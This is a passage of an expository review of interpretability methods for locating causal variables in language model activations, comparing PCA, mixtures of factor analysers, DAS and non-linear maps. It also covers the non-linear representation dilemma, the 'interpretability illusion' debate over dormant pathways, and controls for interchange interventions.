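Mueller and colleagues raise the possibilities that the models may not use a carry at all, or that the carry exists but does not lie in a linear subspace. Llama did month arithmetic by a different method from the one its circular representation suggested, which is a reason to take the first possibility seriously.

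### Mixtures of factor analysers on the same tasks

Shafran and colleagues tested their mixtures of factor analysers on the city facts and on the position variable in the colour questions. They used the same kind of mask to choose which region probabilities and local coordinates to swap. Swapping region probabilities moves an activation from one region's centre towards another's.

| Variable | Gemma-2: PCA | Gemma-2: mixture | Gemma-2: DAS | Llama-3.1: PCA | Llama-3.1: mixture | Llama-3.1: DAS |
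|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Position, multiple choice | 77.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

On the city facts, the mixtures beat PCA by 7 to 16 points. They also beat the SAEs, but that comparison is less fair because Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own training prompts, while the SAEs were general-purpose. Mixtures trained on general text might lose some of the advantage.

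The mixtures' small lead over DAS on continents is weak evidence that they work better, because Shafran and colleagues scored them on the validation split, which Mueller and colleagues provide for tuning, and copied the other scores from the original benchmark. On multiple choice, the mixture was slightly better than PCA in Gemma and slightly worse in Llama. The validation split for that task has only 50 questions, so neither difference is large enough to rank the methods.

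A further test on Gemma explains some of the pattern. When Shafran and colleagues allowed the mask to choose only region centres, accuracy hardly changed on the city facts (86, 64 and 59 per cent) but fell from 80 to 39 per cent on multiple choice. A city's continent seems to determine roughly where its activation lies, while the position of an answer appears as variation within a region. PCA applied to all the activations at once has to represent both kinds of difference with the same axes.

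### Non-linear maps and the risk of fitting anything

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on the benchmark. One team entered the part on causal variables, with two non-linear versions of DAS. The first passes the activation through a small neural network during training, and the second uses only a simple squashing function. In Llama, both raised DAS's best-layer score from 83 to 89 per cent for continents and from 70 to 79 for languages. For countries, the scores rose from 64 to 78 and 79. For the carry, the simpler version scored 65, the same as DAS, and the team did not enter the other version. There were no entries for Gemma.

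A more flexible map can fit a mechanism that the network lacks, so a higher score is not necessarily better evidence. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between activations and causal variables can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer can lead to every possible output.

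Roughly, the first assumption lets the map contain a table of which input produced which activation. After a swap, the map can use this table to work out the answer the algorithm would give. The second assumption guarantees that some activation makes the network produce that answer, and the map can supply that activation. Because the map itself has carried out the algorithm, we learn nothing about the network from a perfect score.

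Sutter and colleagues showed that trained maps can come close to this in practice, using indirect object identification and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Non-linear maps also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only late in training, around when the model learned the task.

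More flexible maps can also make it harder to localise a variable. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three, so their scores did not distinguish the layers.

Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so linear maps are not safe either. Their results also do not show that networks represent everything linearly. They recommend linear maps when the analyst has reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

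The objection may not apply fully to the competition entries. According to Arad and colleagues, the first method uses its extra network only during training, so the final map may be much simpler than the ones in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Arad and colleagues still call for more controls before anyone concludes that these methods find variables the model uses.

### Activating a dormant pathway

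A linear intervention can also mislead by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example. A network takes a number $x$, computes the three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and adds twice the second value to the third, so its output is $x$. The third value carries the signal. The first also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

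Now swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third value. Let the original input be 1 and the other input be 5. The hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$, and the swap gives

$$(1, 0, 1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(1, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the direction represented the input. The swap activated the second value through the variation in the first.

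PCA would give a different direction here: PC1 is $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, because the activations vary only along that line. Swapping along it gives $(5, 0, 5)$, which the network produces for an input of 5. In larger networks, however, swapping some principal components and not others can create combinations that never occur.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, searching the 3,072 hidden values of the MLP in layer 8 and, separately, the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden values have no effect on anything later.

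The table shows how much each swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the model had no preference on average, and a larger reduction means it favoured the other name.

| What the intervention swaps | MLP (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
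| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted a part as disconnected if three attention heads known to matter for the task could not read it. Removing the disconnected part hardly changes the effect of the residual-stream direction but eliminates most of the effect of the MLP direction. The last row is even stronger evidence, because replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly increased the preference. If the MLP normally carried information about the order of the names, the replacement should have reduced the preference.

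### The reply and what it leaves open

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations can vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. In the small network they use as an example, the third hidden value carries the signal, but keeping only the connected part of its direction changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so Makelov and colleagues' test would reject the correct direction.

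That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If the analyst rescales it to length 1, as swapping a whole subspace requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the connected parts of both directions lie along the same line. Both directions then pass the test, so the analyst can't use this network to check whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction between the network's hidden directions is artificial, since rotating the axes would exchange their roles.

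Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual-stream direction. They regard 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any structure, and an analyst who required high interchange intervention accuracy would have discarded that direction. Makelov and colleagues favour measuring the change in preference because several components often share a task, and three components with effects of this size would together reverse the answer.

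Accuracy was adequate in Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along directions in the MLPs changed the model's answers, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The effect disappeared when the disconnected part of each direction was removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation did very little. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the MLP stored the fact.

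The two groups mostly agree about what the intervention does but disagree about what to call it. Localisation depends on whether the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes, and the swaps of whole activations suggest that these MLPs don't. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two parts of the MLP could instead both carry the information and cancel each other out, but consider this unlikely in so many layers. They also expect fewer false results in the residual stream, where the benchmark makes most of its interventions, because earlier layers can't bypass it.

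### Controls for a causal test

An intervention should work on inputs that were not used to choose the direction. Makelov and colleagues tested theirs with new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that DAS can overfit if the training data contain only a few names. Testing on new inputs also exposes some overly flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map failed when the training and test names differed, a problem that new examples built from the same names would not have revealed.

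Interventions of equal size along random directions show how much any disturbance of the activation would change the output. Mueller and colleagues did not include them among their baselines for causal variables, although their separate comparison of circuits has a random baseline. A fair control should change the activation by the same distance as the directions being tested, and matching the number of directions does not ensure this. A random subspace with $k$ of the activation's $d$ dimensions contains, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of the squared difference between two activations. For the city facts, that is one eighth, and leading principal components would usually contain much more. Using a random subspace with more dimensions is one way to match the distance.

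For a learned method, the random directions should also go through the same selection. DAS searches for a direction that produces the intended effect, so comparing its result with an unselected direction is too easy a test. Makelov and colleagues applied a stricter control by replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original, which shows that a successful search does not have to depend on anything the MLP has learned.

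An intervention on one variable should not change behaviour that does not depend on that variable. The city task tests for this, since changing a city's continent should not change the answer to a question about its language. Without such questions, swapping the whole activation could look like a precise edit. The task covers only three facts about each city, so an intervention that passes could still change the model's answers to other questions about the city.

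Finally, the replacement values should occur naturally. Interchange interventions take them from a real input, which is safer than adding noise or choosing an arbitrary constant. But combining values from two real inputs can still produce an activation that never occurs naturally. This happened in the small network, where the second hidden value became 2 although it is always 0 in normal use. The analyst therefore needs to check the complete activation after the swap. PCA can help, because a large change along a component that normally has almost no variance is a sign that the network would never reach that state by itself.
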